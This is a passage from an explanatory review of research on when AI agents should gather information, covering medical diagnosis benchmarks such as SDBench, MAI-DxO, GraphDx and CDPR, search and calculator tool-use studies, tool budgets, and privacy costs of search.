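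Another model scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counts as correct. A 4 means that doctors would treat the patient in largely the same way as they would with the correct diagnosis, so the benchmark ignores most distinctions that wouldn't change a decision.

Each visit costs $300 and covers any number of questions until the next order for tests. To price the tests, a program translates each order into standard US billing codes and looks them up in a large health system's 2023 price list.

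### Accuracy and cost

Nori and colleagues recruited 21 doctors from the US and the UK, with a median of 12 years' experience. The doctors worked on the 56 most recent of the 304 cases, and the AI systems worked on all of them. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, runs on top of an existing language model, OpenAI's o3 in these results.

| Diagnostician | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
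| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, ensemble | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The ensemble runs MAI-DxO several times on the same case, then picks the best diagnosis. Its bill includes every test that any run ordered, with duplicates counted once.

With no budget limit, MAI-DxO spent 40% less than o3 on diagnosis. Its accuracy was 3.3 points higher, but that difference was not statistically significant, though the ensemble's gain was. Computing cost only about 15 cents per case, so an agent should think longer if that lets it avoid even one cheap blood test.

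The best version depends on the value of a correct diagnosis, which the benchmark doesn't specify. Switching from the budgeted version to the ensemble costs $4,788 more per case and raises accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, or about $85,500 for each additional correct diagnosis. That would be well worth paying to diagnose a curable cancer, but not an illness that clears up by itself.

### Five doctors played by one model

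In MAI-DxO, a single language model plays five doctors, who debate each step before the system acts:

| Role | Job |
|---|---|
| Dr. Hypothesis | Keeps the three likeliest diagnoses with their probabilities and updates them after each finding |
| Dr. Test-Chooser | Picks up to three tests that best separate the leading diagnoses |
| Dr. Challenger | Looks for evidence against the favourite and proposes tests that could disprove it |
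| Dr. Stewardship | Suggests cheaper equivalents and vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little |
| Dr. Checklist | Checks that test names are valid and that the reasoning is consistent |

Dr. Hypothesis supplies the prior, Dr. Test-Chooser estimates what each test would reveal, and Dr. Stewardship weighs that information against the test's price. Together they approximate a value-of-information calculation, although the model reasons in words and never evaluates the formula. Dr. Challenger guards against a bad prior, and Dr. Checklist does only quality control.

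In the budgeted version, a separate model call estimates the price of each proposed test, and the panel can cancel tests after seeing the estimate. This halved the bill and lowered accuracy by two points.

The panel commits to a diagnosis when its certainty passes a threshold, a rule that ignores the stakes, as Dong and colleagues objected.

### The patient who drank hand sanitizer

One patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal became ill after drinking hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered expensive tests, including a brain scan and an EEG, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. In MAI-DxO's first round, Dr. Hypothesis suggested that the patient might have been exposed to a toxin in the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, and the patient admitted drinking it. A test for toxic alcohols confirmed the diagnosis,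 and the total cost was $795.

Some made-up probabilities show why the question was such a good buy. Suppose the agent assigns a 60% probability to antibiotic poisoning, 15% to a toxin swallowed in the hospital, and 25% to other causes. Without more information, it would blame the antibiotics and be right 60% of the time. Suppose also that a patient who drank something would admit it 80% of the time. The agent would then hear an admission in 12% of cases and switch to the right diagnosis. After a denial it would still blame the antibiotics, so the question raises its chance of being right from 60% to 72%. The question adds nothing to the bill if the agent is already paying for the visit. A brain scan that would reveal some other cause in 5% of cases raises the chance only to 65% and costs much more.

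Nori and colleagues judged that o3 alone "seemed to lack a theory of information value". It ordered tests that were reasonable for the diagnoses it was considering, without comparing how much each would reduce its uncertainty per dollar. But they had instructed the plain models only to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, with no mention of prices. Some of MAI-DxO's savings may therefore come from its instructions to consider cost rather than from its panel. Running o3 alone with a price list would have separated the two effects.

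### When the right diagnosis is not on the list

Suppose the agent never thinks of a swallowed toxin. It then assigns zero probability to the patient admitting to drinking hand sanitizer, so it calculates that asking about it is worth nothing, while the brain scan still looks useful. Better arithmetic wouldn't help, because the formula averages only over possibilities the agent has thought of. A missing hypothesis makes the agent undervalue tests that would reveal it, and can make it overvalue tests that only distinguish between wrong diagnoses.

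Models that did little testing got 30–50% of cases right, while those that spent $4,000 to $7,900 per case got 70–79%. Nori and colleagues describe the weaker models' smaller bills as a "false economy". They argue that these models considered too few diagnoses and so never ordered the tests that would have confirmed or excluded the others.

The pattern fits this explanation, but weaker models are presumably also worse at interpreting results. MAI-DxO with a budget spent less than GPT-4o and was right far more often, so low spending isn't a fault in itself. More direct evidence comes from a study by Arya Rao and colleagues at Harvard Medical School, which found that models were accurate at the final diagnosis but poorer at listing the possible ones, according to HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026). An agent that has to order the tests needs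 to suspect the disease first, while one that gets the whole file can often recognise it from the results.

*Science* published an updated version of the Microsoft study, using GPT-5 as the underlying model, in October 2026. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes one of its cases, a patient with repeated falls, weak legs, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone ordered several tests for nerve disorders and gave a vague explanation involving many factors. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, which pointed to scurvy, and confirmed the diagnosis by measuring vitamin C.

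An agent can allow for gaps in its list of diagnoses by keeping some probability for "something else". This makes broad, cheap questions more attractive, such as what the patient has swallowed recently, because an unexpected answer can suggest a new diagnosis. MAI-DxO's working list holds only three diagnoses, and the system relies mainly on Dr. Challenger to allow for others.

### Hard cases and lone generalists

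Every patient in the 304 cases has something wrong with them, usually something unusual. In ordinary practice, most suspicions of rare disease are mistaken. If a test is right 90% of the time and 1% of the people who take it have the disease, only one positive result in twelve is correct. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false alarms. An agent that keeps testing until it finds a rare disease could do well on SDBench but badly in a family doctor's office.

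The comparison also put the doctors at a disadvantage. All were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to specialists. Nori and colleagues barred them from using search engines and other references because the solutions are online. In the updated study, DoNews reports, doctors were right in about 22% of the cases without references and 36% with them. MAI-DxO reached 83.2% at $5,430 per case, or 80.9% at $2,241 with a budget. The doctors with references spent $4,725, well above the $2,963 spent by doctors without references in the 2025 study. Reading may have led them to consider more diseases and so order more tests, though the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

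The update added 325 emergency department cases, which EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) describes as more typical. MAI-DxO got 80% of them right, and doctors got 47%. The comparison still left out specialist teams. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that the panel's gains were limited in emergency cases, so much of the 80% probably comes from the underlying model.

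Nori and colleagues also use money as a stand-in for pain, risk and delay. If a biopsy and a scan have the same price, SDBench counts them equally, even though a biopsy can injure the patient. Prices also leave out delay, which matters for one of their results. They normally let MAI-DxO order up to three tests at a time, but on the 56 most recent cases they also tried one at a time. Accuracy was 83.9% either way, and ordering one at a time cut the bill from $5,084 to $3,991, because each result could make the next test unnecessary. But real patients would wait longer for a diagnosis, and if the wait added more than $1,093 to the cost of a hospital stay, ordering tests together would be cheaper.

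### From expert systems to GraphDx

Long before language models, researchers wrote programs that used probability and decision theory to choose medical tests. Nori and colleagues cite Gorry and Barnett's 1968 work on kidney disease, the Pathfinder system for pathology in the 1980s, and a 1997 system for trauma care. Eric Horvitz, who helped develop the last two, also co-wrote the SDBench paper. Some of these programs performed as well as experts, but experts had to supply detailed figures on how often each disease produces each finding. With 100 diseases and 500 findings, that could mean 50,000 figures, and few hospitals adopted the systems.

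*GraphDx* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model supply this knowledge instead. For each disease on a list, the model names the typical findings and rates how often each is present, on a four-step scale from "almost always present" to "almost never present". It also names the tests that can check each finding and rates their cost and invasiveness. This produces a network linking diseases to findings and findings to tests.

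During a consultation, the language model translates the patient's answers and results into findings. A program then gives each disease points for expected findings that are present and takes points away for those that are absent. It ranks the possible tests by

Score = Σ (usefulness of each finding × how well the test checks it) / (1 + cost × invasiveness)

A finding is useful if it bears on the leading diseases and if its frequency differs between them. The score is a shortcut, because Tan and colleagues considered the full value of information too slow to compute during a conversation. A finding that all the leading diseases share can still score well, although it doesn't help distinguish them. The score is also never negative, so it can rank tests but can't show that none is worth ordering, and the language model decides when to stop.

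Tan and colleagues tested GraphDx on 200 cases based on medical exam questions and 200 from MIMIC-IV, a database of real hospital records. The table shows the share of MIMIC-IV cases that each method diagnosed successfully and the average cost of its tests.

| Language model | Alone | In MAI-DxO | In GraphDx |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.8%, $737 | 45.0%, $1,497 | 83.0%, $341 |
| Kimi-k2 | 54.2%, $1,041 | 45.0%, $957 | 79.3%, $658 |
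| Llama-3.3 | 50.3%, $1,164 | 30.8%, $1,820 | 82.2%, $712 |

MAI-DxO made all three models less accurate here, although Nori and colleagues had found that it helped every sufficiently capable model they tried. Tan and colleagues think that its instructions are too complicated for weaker models and that messy hospital notes disrupt the debate.

Llama-3.3 alone succeeded on 65.7% of the exam cases. With GraphDx's network but not its scoring program, it succeeded on 77.5%, and with both, 88.3%. The network's knowledge and the program's calculations therefore contributed about equally to the higher success rate. The cost also fell at each step, from $1,857 to $1,286 and then $1,066.

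GraphDx has an advantage in these tests if the right disease is already in its network. Tan and colleagues therefore tested DeepSeek-V3 with and without GraphDx on MIMIC-IV cases whose true diagnosis they had left out of the network. GraphDx averaged 7.65 points out of 10, compared with 6.66 for the model alone, and spent $575 instead of $743. This 23% saving was smaller than the 54% on the main set, where GraphDx also had a larger lead in score, 8.27 to 6.60. GraphDx still helped with the disease missing because the language model may name a disease that isn't in the network, and a symptom such as chest pain requires much the same tests whatever the cause.

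### Training a model to choose tests

A model can also learn to choose tests by training on past cases. If training rewards only the final diagnosis, a wasteful series of tests gets the same reward as an efficient one that reaches the same diagnosis. *CDPR* (Peng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) instead scores individual choices, using 23,377 cases from MIMIC-IV and the small model Qwen3-4B.

The method looks for points in a case where the model picks different next steps when prompted several times. It takes up to four of these steps and simulates how the case would continue after each, for at most three further steps. Each continuation scores 1 for a correct diagnosis, minus penalties for the number of tests, their price and any requests for unavailable tests. The reward for the chosen step is its average score minus the average over all the candidates. If a blood test averages 0.6 and the candidates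 average 0.45, the reward for choosing the blood test is 0.15. The simulations thus estimate a test's net value relative to the alternatives, without anyone having to specify probabilities.

The table gives averages over new MIMIC-IV cases, a Chinese benchmark and the records of a partner hospital.

| Model | Correct | Tests per case | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 34.4% | 1.20 | $31.82 |
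| Qwen3-4B, rewarded only for correct diagnoses | 42.8% | 2.57 | $39.73 |
| Qwen3-4B with CDPR | 47.4% | 2.12 | $23.52 |
| GPT-5.4, untrained for the task | 45.3% | 1.65 | $49.55 |

The trained model orders more tests than the untrained one but chooses cheaper ones. When Peng and colleagues removed the penalty for price, the number of tests on MIMIC-IV cases rose only from 2.10 to 2.20, but the cost rose from $36.65 to $79.20. Three physicians rated 300 decisions without knowing which model had made them, and they gave CDPR the highest marks for diagnostic gain and cost-effectiveness.

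The dollar figures are not comparable with SDBench's. Peng and colleagues took their prices from US government fee schedules, and in one sample case a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis costs $29.73, less than the price of five blood counts. If scans are in fact much more expensive relative to blood tests, the model has learned to order too many scans. The model also loses points for ordering any test that isn't in the patient's record, even a sensible one that the original doctors didn't order. SDBench avoids this problem by inventing results for such tests.

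Results from the partner hospital suggest that the training can make a model spend too little on tests. CDPR diagnosed 30.1% of cases there correctly, at $16.58 per case, and GPT-5.4 diagnosed 37.0% correctly, at $67.39. GPT-5.4 thus cost about $735 more than CDPR for each additional correct diagnosis, which most patients would consider cheap. DiagAgent-14B, a larger model that other researchers had trained for diagnosis, got 34.2% right at $263.17. Peng and colleagues prefer CDPR's trade-off, but even DiagAgent cost only about $5,900 more per additional correct diagnosis. These larger models may also have more medical knowledge, so extra testing may not explain their whole advantage.

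### Real patients

There is still little evidence from ordinary care. M3 Global Research reports that Harvard researchers tested OpenAI's o1-preview on the charts of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model's diagnoses were correct or nearly correct in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians. The model worked from information that hospital staff had already collected, so the study did not test whether it could choose what to collect.

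Google's AMIE system has gathered information from real patients. DoNews describes a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which 98 people typed answers to its questions at home before seeing a doctor. Physicians supervised every conversation live, and the doctor could read the transcript or a summary before the appointment. The study tested feasibility, and AMIE's task was to take a history, which mainly uses the patient's time.

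Microsoft plans a study of MAI-DxO at the same hospital, in which patients will interact with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. EconoTimes reports that the company has given no start date. The comparison can measure accuracy, but doctors would have to act on the system's choices and follow the patients afterwards to find out whether it saves money on tests or misses illnesses by ordering too few.

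## Deciding when to call a search engine or a calculator

A language model with a search engine faces a smaller version of the doctor's decision with almost every question. It can answer from what it learned in training or search first, which takes time and money and can make the answer worse. Ding and colleagues tested one small model on this choice in their lookup task, and Qinyuan Wu and colleagues tested seven models with two tools in *To Call or Not to Call*.

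### Every question with and without the tool

Wu and colleagues had seven models answer every question under three conditions: without the tool, with a required tool call, and with the model deciding whether to call the tool. Six are open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, and the seventh is OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Task | Tool | Questions | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | Search | 500 | Write a paragraph about something mentioned in real chats |
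| User queries | Search | 500 | Answer questions from real chats |
| Short facts | Search | 314 | Answer questions such as where the singer Usher was born |
| Word problems | Calculator | 1,319 | Solve school problems with very large numbers |
| Chained products | Calculator | 1,000 | Multiply several numbers of up to four digits |
| Large squares | Calculator | 1,000 | Square a number of 4 to 40 digits |

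The search tool returned at most five titles, snippets and links. Many current agents also read whole pages and search again, so search is probably worth more to them than it was here.

The paper measures need, utility and affordability. A model needs the tool if its answer without it is wrong or, in the first two tasks, if fewer than about 90% of the answer's claims are correct. (GPT-4o split these answers into claims and checked each one on the web.) The tool's utility is the score with the tool minus the score without it. Affordability is whether that gain justifies the price, and an agent with a limited number of calls should use them on the questions with the largest gains.

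Need limits utility, because a call can add at most 0.2 to an answer that already scores 0.8 out of 1. Utility here is the gain observed in one pair of runs, whereas the value of information is the gain the agent could expect before making the call.

### How well the models chose

The table gives scores for the entity task and the share of questions on which each model chose to search. The hindsight optimum is the score of an imaginary agent that sees the result with and without the tool and keeps the better one.

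| Model | Never search | Always search | Own choice | Searches by own choice | Hindsight optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 30% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 56% | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 95% | 0.87 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 92% | 0.85 |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0% | 0.88 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 100% | 0.83 |
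| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 32% | 0.94 |

Mistral never searched, and it scored 0.13 less than it would have by always searching. (One appendix table lists 172 searches for Mistral, but with the same score of 0.70.) Never searching makes sense for Mistral only if a search costs more than 13% of the value of a fully correct paragraph. For GPT-5.5, the break-even cost is only about 1%, because the model could already supply most of the information a search would return.

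GPT-OSS-120B chose its searches well. It scored 0.72, compared with about 0.66 if it had searched on a random 30% of the questions. On the user queries, its score fell from 0.53 to 0.45 when it had to search every time, but rose to 0.57 when it could choose. Searching did not measurably improve GPT-5.5's score on the entity task. On the short facts, GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.65 to 0.57 when it had to search every time, and was 0.66 when it could choose.

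The models in these runs weren't given the cost of a search or the value of a better answer, so there is no correct number of searches to compare them with. The results can show whether a model searched on the right questions, but they suggest that a model searched too little overall only in extreme cases like Mistral's.

### When a call makes a good answer worse

GPT-OSS-120B needed help with 350 of the 500 entities. Searching moved its answers on 154 of these (44%) into a higher band of accuracy. Its answers on the other 150 entities were already good, and searching moved 48 of them (32%) into a lower band.

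Asked what it knew about "Sky Blue", GPT-OSS-120B described the colour without searching, and every claim was correct. When it searched, it found pages about football clubs, so it wrote about Coventry City and a women's team in New Jersey, and only 58% of its claims were correct.

The 32% figure probably overstates the damage. In a paragraph with eight claims, a single error moves the answer out of the top band, and any rewording might introduce one. The measure also favours vague answers, because it is harder to be wrong when saying that a colour is calming than when giving the year a club was founded. When Wu and colleagues had a language model grade the same answers for completeness and relevance, searching lowered the scores of 11.4% of the answers with full marks for completeness and 8.5% of those with full marks for relevance.

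Calling a calculator can make answers worse, even though it returns no misleading web pages. On the word problems, Llama3.2-3B used the calculator to fix 10 answers it had gotten wrong without it, but got 219 wrong that it had gotten right. Its score fell from 0.18 to 0.02, and it chose to call the calculator on 97% of the problems. Good's theorem, that free information never hurts on average, assumes an agent that makes sound use of what it learns. Llama evidently could not turn a problem into the right calculation or use the result in its answer.

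Wu and colleagues also count harmless calls as overuse. GPT-5.5 called the calculator for 66% of the chained products, although it got 99% of them right without help. But this calculator was free and raised the score to 100%, so calling it was reasonable unless the delay mattered.

### How much of the gap is luck

On the entity task, GPT-5.5's hindsight optimum, which takes the better of two answers after seeing both scores, is 0.09 above the score from its own choices. Better decisions could not close all of that gap, because picking the answer after seeing the scores raises the result even if the tool doesn't help.

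Suppose the tool has no effect and the model gets a question right with probability p on each attempt, independently. At least one of two attempts is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)², so keeping the better one gains

1 − (1 − p)² − p = p(1 − p)

If p is 0.85 for every question, the hindsight optimum is 0.978, and the whole gain of 0.128 is luck. Now suppose the model always gets 80% of the questions right, always gets 10% wrong, and has an even chance on the remaining 10%. Its average is still 0.85, but keeping the better answer gains only 0.025. The gain from luck depends on how much the answers vary between runs, and we can't measure that with one run per condition. GPT-5.5's gap of 0.09 lies between 0.025 and 0.128, so luck could account for much of it.

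The same thing happens when each score is the share of claims that are correct. Wu and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 at temperature 1, where a model picks its words partly at random, and the open models at temperature 0, which removes most of this randomness. Even so, adding search results to the prompt changes how a model words its answer and which claims it makes, whether or not the results are useful. Wu and colleagues describe the hindsight policy as an upper bound and say that no agent could follow it in practice.

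Running a model several times with and without search separates luck from real differences in how much search helps. In *SearchHorizonBench*, Ning, Li and Kong (2026) had DeepSeek's models answer immediately four times and search before answering four times, all from the same starting point. To measure how much the true gain varies between questions, they multiplied the results of separate runs instead of squaring the result of one. Luck in one run is unrelated to luck in another, so it averages out of the product.

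On 1,632 questions, searching raised the success rate by an average of 5.7 percentage points, but the benefit varied widely between questions, with a standard deviation of 21.4 points. For example, the model gave Leonard Nathan's birthplace correctly in one of four attempts without searching and in all four when it searched.

Ning and colleagues also put a price on tokens. In their main setting, 1,000 tokens cost 0.5% of the value of a correct answer, which fits a user who pays $1 per million tokens and values a correct answer at 20 cents. On a set of 400 questions, searching raised the success rate from 69.4% to 73.6% and used 5,760 more tokens per question. Subtracting the token cost of 2.9 points from the gain of 4.2 points leaves 1.3 points, so always searching was slightly better than never searching. On the larger set, a selector that saw sample runs of each question, with the tokens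 for those runs not counted, beat the better of these two policies by about 2.5 points. That is a more realistic estimate of what good decisions about searching can add, at least for questions of this kind.

### Why need is easier to predict than utility

Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict need and utility from a model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes just before it starts to answer. They report each classifier's AUROC, a score on which random guessing gets 0.5. For need, AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a question the model needs help with above one the model can handle alone.

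| Model | Need, entities | Utility, entities | Need, short facts | Utility, short facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

A model's need for a search depends only on what it can do alone, which its hidden state partly reflects. The search's utility also depends on what it will return and how well the model will use the results. Suppose a model knows nothing about two local musicians, one with a website and one who has never appeared online. It needs help equally with both, but a search helps only with the first, and nothing in the model's hidden state distinguishes them. Giving the classifier a description of the tool did not reliably improve its predictions, presumably because a description doesn't reveal what a particular search will find.

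Utility is also harder to learn from examples. It is the difference between the scores of two runs, so each training example contains random variation from both.

Ning and colleagues also found that a question's difficulty is easier to predict than the benefit of searching. They used past results to correct a model's forecasts of its own success, which reduced the forecast error by 16.2%. Of this improvement, 99.9% came from better estimates of how hard each question was. None of their methods explained as much as 2% of the variation in how much searching helped, and training on up to 1,100 questions made little difference.

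Predictions of need can still help an agent ration its calls. When Qwen3-30B-IT could search on only 40% of the entities, the need classifier raised its score from 0.74 to 0.78. However, the comparison favors the classifier, which ranked all 500 questions before any searches were made, while the model took them in order and used up its searches on the first 200 it chose to look up. GPT-OSS-120B, which was already selective about searching, scored 0.72 with or without the classifier and made fewer searches without it.

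Basing the decision on need can also lower a model's score. On the word problems, the classifier made Mistral call the calculator for 43% of the questions, and Mistral's score fell from 0.51 to 0.43. Mistral did need help with many of those problems, but it used the calculator so badly that calling it every time gave a score of only 0.28.

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the hidden states of six models to predict whether the model needed a tool, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. These figures are higher than those of Wu and colleagues, probably because Sun, Liu and colleagues designed their tasks to have a clear boundary between needing and not needing a tool. Using the predictions to decide when to call a tool cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%.

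The models evidently don't make full use of this signal. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, had four small models answer each question ten times without a tool, and counted a tool as necessary if any of the ten answers was wrong. The models' choices about whether to call a tool didn't match this standard on 26.5–54.0% of arithmetic questions and 30.8–41.8% of factual ones. In most of these cases, a classifier could correctly detect from the model's hidden state whether a tool was necessary, but the model still made the wrong choice. This standard is strict. A model that is right 95% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts, so some of the calls that it "should" have made would have helped very little.

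### Keeping to a budget

Wu and colleagues also gave models an imaginary budget of $10,000 for the whole set of questions and varied the price of a search. Some prompts stated how many searches the model could still afford. Others gave only the price and the number of searches so far, so the model had to calculate how many it had left.

When the prompt included the remaining number, most models searched less as the price rose, but they still overspent. Gemma and Qwen3-30B-IT often overspent even when a search cost more than $50. When the models had to work out the remaining number themselves, none of them kept their searches under control.

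The models also failed to use their searches on the questions where, in hindsight, searching would have helped most. That standard is harsh, because a model that sees one question at a time can't know whether a better use for its last search will come along. A simple program can count calls and block any that exceed the budget. Deciding which calls to keep is harder, because it depends on how useful each search is and how useful later ones might be.

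### Tools whose prices change

In *To Call or Not to Call*, a model has one tool and must decide whether to use it. *CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether models can find the cheapest way to get information they certainly need. Each of its 381 tasks is a travel-planning request that takes a fixed series of steps. Every step has its own tool, with a random price between 15 and 25. Bundled tools carry out several steps at once, for slightly more or less than the total for the separate tools.

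Suppose the tools for three steps cost 20, 18 and 22, and a bundle covering the first two steps costs 35. The cheapest plan uses the bundle and costs 57, compared with 60 for the three separate tools. If a bundle exists for every run of consecutive steps except the whole task, a five-step task has 15 possible plans and an eight-step task has 127.

| Model | Cheapest plan, five steps | Cheapest plan, eight steps |
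|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.5% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.5% | 1.6% |
| Picking the step with the lowest average price | 10.8% | 3.4% |

The measure counts a plan as correct only if every call matches the cheapest plan, so even a near miss counts as a failure. Most of GPT-5's failures in the eight-step tasks added little to the cost. When *CostBench* leaves out runs with unnecessary calls, GPT-5 overspent on average by about one-eighteenth as much as the simple rule in the last row. With those runs included, it overspent by more than half as much as the rule, so GPT-5 lost more by making redundant calls than by misjudging prices.

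In other tests, partway through a task, prices or the user's preferences changed, a tool stopped working, or some of the bundles disappeared. When prices changed, GPT-5 found the cheapest plan about 20 percentage points less often, and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost 40 points less often. In the hardest version, GPT-5 found the cheapest plan only 34.9% of the time.

Losing a tool changed the best plan more than a price change did, but it hurt the models' performance less. The environment announced when a tool was unavailable, but the models had to notice new prices themselves. An agent that calculates the net value of a call only once, at the start of a task, will also miss any later price change.

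All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. An ordinary shortest-path program does the underlying calculation correctly every time, so an agent that can run code doesn't need to work it out by reasoning alone.

### Searching too long and stopping too soon

Some questions have no answer, so searching can't find one. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. With search, the models answered 68.8% of the answerable questions correctly, up from 55.5% without it. But they declined to answer 47.7% of the unanswerable ones, down from 54.7%.

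A fruitless search ought to make an agent more confident that a question has no answer. But web pages rarely indicate that something is unknown. Only 13–22% of the documents the models retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. When all the retrieved documents did, the models declined to answer at least about 90% of the time.

Telling the six models tested that they could decline raised the share of unanswerable questions they declined from 50.2% to 60.2%, and lowered their accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points. Part of the problem was therefore that the models treated an answer as required.

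Agents may also keep searching after recognising that a search has failed. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents whose source kept failing rated its results as useless but continued to query it. Raising their limit from 8 to 16 actions roughly doubled the number of calls to the failing source without improving success. Yet when Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B had a slower backup source, they switched to it at the first useless result, so they could act on their judgement when that meant searching elsewhere, but not when it meant stopping.

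Rewarding a model only for correct answers may encourage it to rely heavily on search. In *SAAS* (2026), a model trained this way had almost stopped answering without searching by the 50th training step.

Shopping agents can also stop searching too early. *CAVEAT* (2026) hid the best product deep in an online shop's results, and GPT-5.6 Sol missed it in all 50 attempts, each time stopping on the first of 88 pages and buying something that met the basic requirements. Agents in the study often stated that they had searched enough, whether or not they had found the best product.

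Overconfidence could explain why agents stop too soon. According to *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), search tools systematically make agents overconfident, because search results are noisy and agents trust them too much. An overconfident agent will undervalue a second search. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) likewise found that agents overestimated their own scores on average. More reasoning made almost no difference to this overestimation, but more information about the task reduced it. The agents also misjudged how useful a tool would be, rarely declining help from a specialist model that was worse at the task than they were.

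### What the newest models have changed

Stronger models now waste fewer calls. In *Beyond Task Success*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models 191 tasks, such as auditing an expense claim from a spreadsheet, a photographed receipt and a policy document. People had listed the facts and intermediate results that each task could require, and a program checked which calls produced a new one. On one task that both models solved, two of GPT-6.1 Sol's three steps produced new evidence, compared with two of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fifteen. Among models from the same company, the better ones usually made fewer calls and did less work that matched nothing on the list.

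Findings that small or older models call tools indiscriminately are therefore a poor guide to the best current models. However, the list gives no credit for checking a fact twice, so a careful model can look wasteful. Ning and colleagues also found that recent models still have difficulty predicting which searches will help.

The leading models still differ greatly in how much they spend. *MKA* (2026) tested them on long professional tasks:

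| Model | Tokens per task | Turns | Minutes | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4 million | 29 | 19 | $6.03 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 7.1 million | 47 | 29 | $5.63 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.0 million | 91 | – | $10.29 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 40.5 million | 129 | 83 | $35.28 |

Claude Opus 5.5 cost almost twice as much as Gemini 4 Carbon and scored 1.33 points lower. Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher than Gemini but cost $29.65 more per task. A client who would otherwise pay a professional for several hours of work might gladly pay that much more for a better result, but wouldn't want to if the cheaper answer was already good enough.

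## When gathering information gives private information away

A search also gives information to whoever runs the search engine. If someone looks up the side effects of lithium, the company can guess that the user, or somebody close to them, is taking it. The net value formula therefore subtracts an amount for lost privacy, which an agent has to estimate because it has no listed price.

*A Utility-Theoretic Approach to Privacy in Online Services* (Krause and Horvitz, 2010) showed how a search engine could make this estimate when deciding which facts to collect about its users. Knowing a user's age group, for example, helps the engine predict which page they want, but it also narrows down who they might be.

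### Benefit and privacy in one formula

The benefit of collecting a set of facts A is the fall in uncertainty about the page the user wants:

U(A) = H(X | Q) − H(X | Q, A)

Here X is the page, Q is the query and H is the average remaining uncertainty in bits, so the benefit is measured as information gain rather than the value of information. The difference is probably minor for a search engine, because it ranks many pages and even a small change in their probabilities can change the order.

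The cost has two parts:

C(A) = chance of identifying the user + total sensitivity of the facts

The first is the chance that an observer who knows the facts and guesses the likeliest user is right. The second covers facts that people dislike sharing even if they remain anonymous. The engine then looks for the set of facts with the highest

F(A) = U(A) − λ × C(A)

where λ is the price of privacy. If λ is 5, raising the chance of identification by 0.1 is worthwhile only if it removes more than half a bit of uncertainty about the page.

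Krause and Horvitz could have measured the loss of privacy in bits as well, but the number of bits lost doesn't show how many people the user could still be. Learning a user's gender removes about one bit of uncertainty whether there were a billion possible users or only two. That is enough for the engine to identify the user if the only possibilities were one man and one woman, but a user among a billion is still anonymous.

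### Why the last fact costs the most

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely users, and each yes-or-no fact halves the number who fit. Each fact then doubles the chance of identification.

| Facts known | Users who fit | Chance of identification | Added by the latest fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 0.001 | – |
| 1 | 512 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

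Together, the ten facts raise the chance of identifying the user from almost zero to 1. If the engine assessed each fact as though it knew nothing else about the user and added up the results, it would estimate an increase of only about 0.01.

A personal detail tends to be less useful the more a search engine already knows about the user. Once the engine knows a user's age group, for example, learning their occupation usually helps less than it would have before. Krause and Horvitz prove that, under certain independence assumptions, benefits diminish and privacy costs accelerate as the engine learns more. They also found both patterns in real search data, where those assumptions need not hold.

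Because of these patterns, if no single further fact is worth the loss of privacy, no group of further facts is either. The engine therefore can't miss a worthwhile pair, as an agent could with the two 60% supplier tests. But it may keep a fact that is no longer worth collecting, because later facts have reduced its benefit and increased the privacy loss it causes.

### Choosing a set of facts

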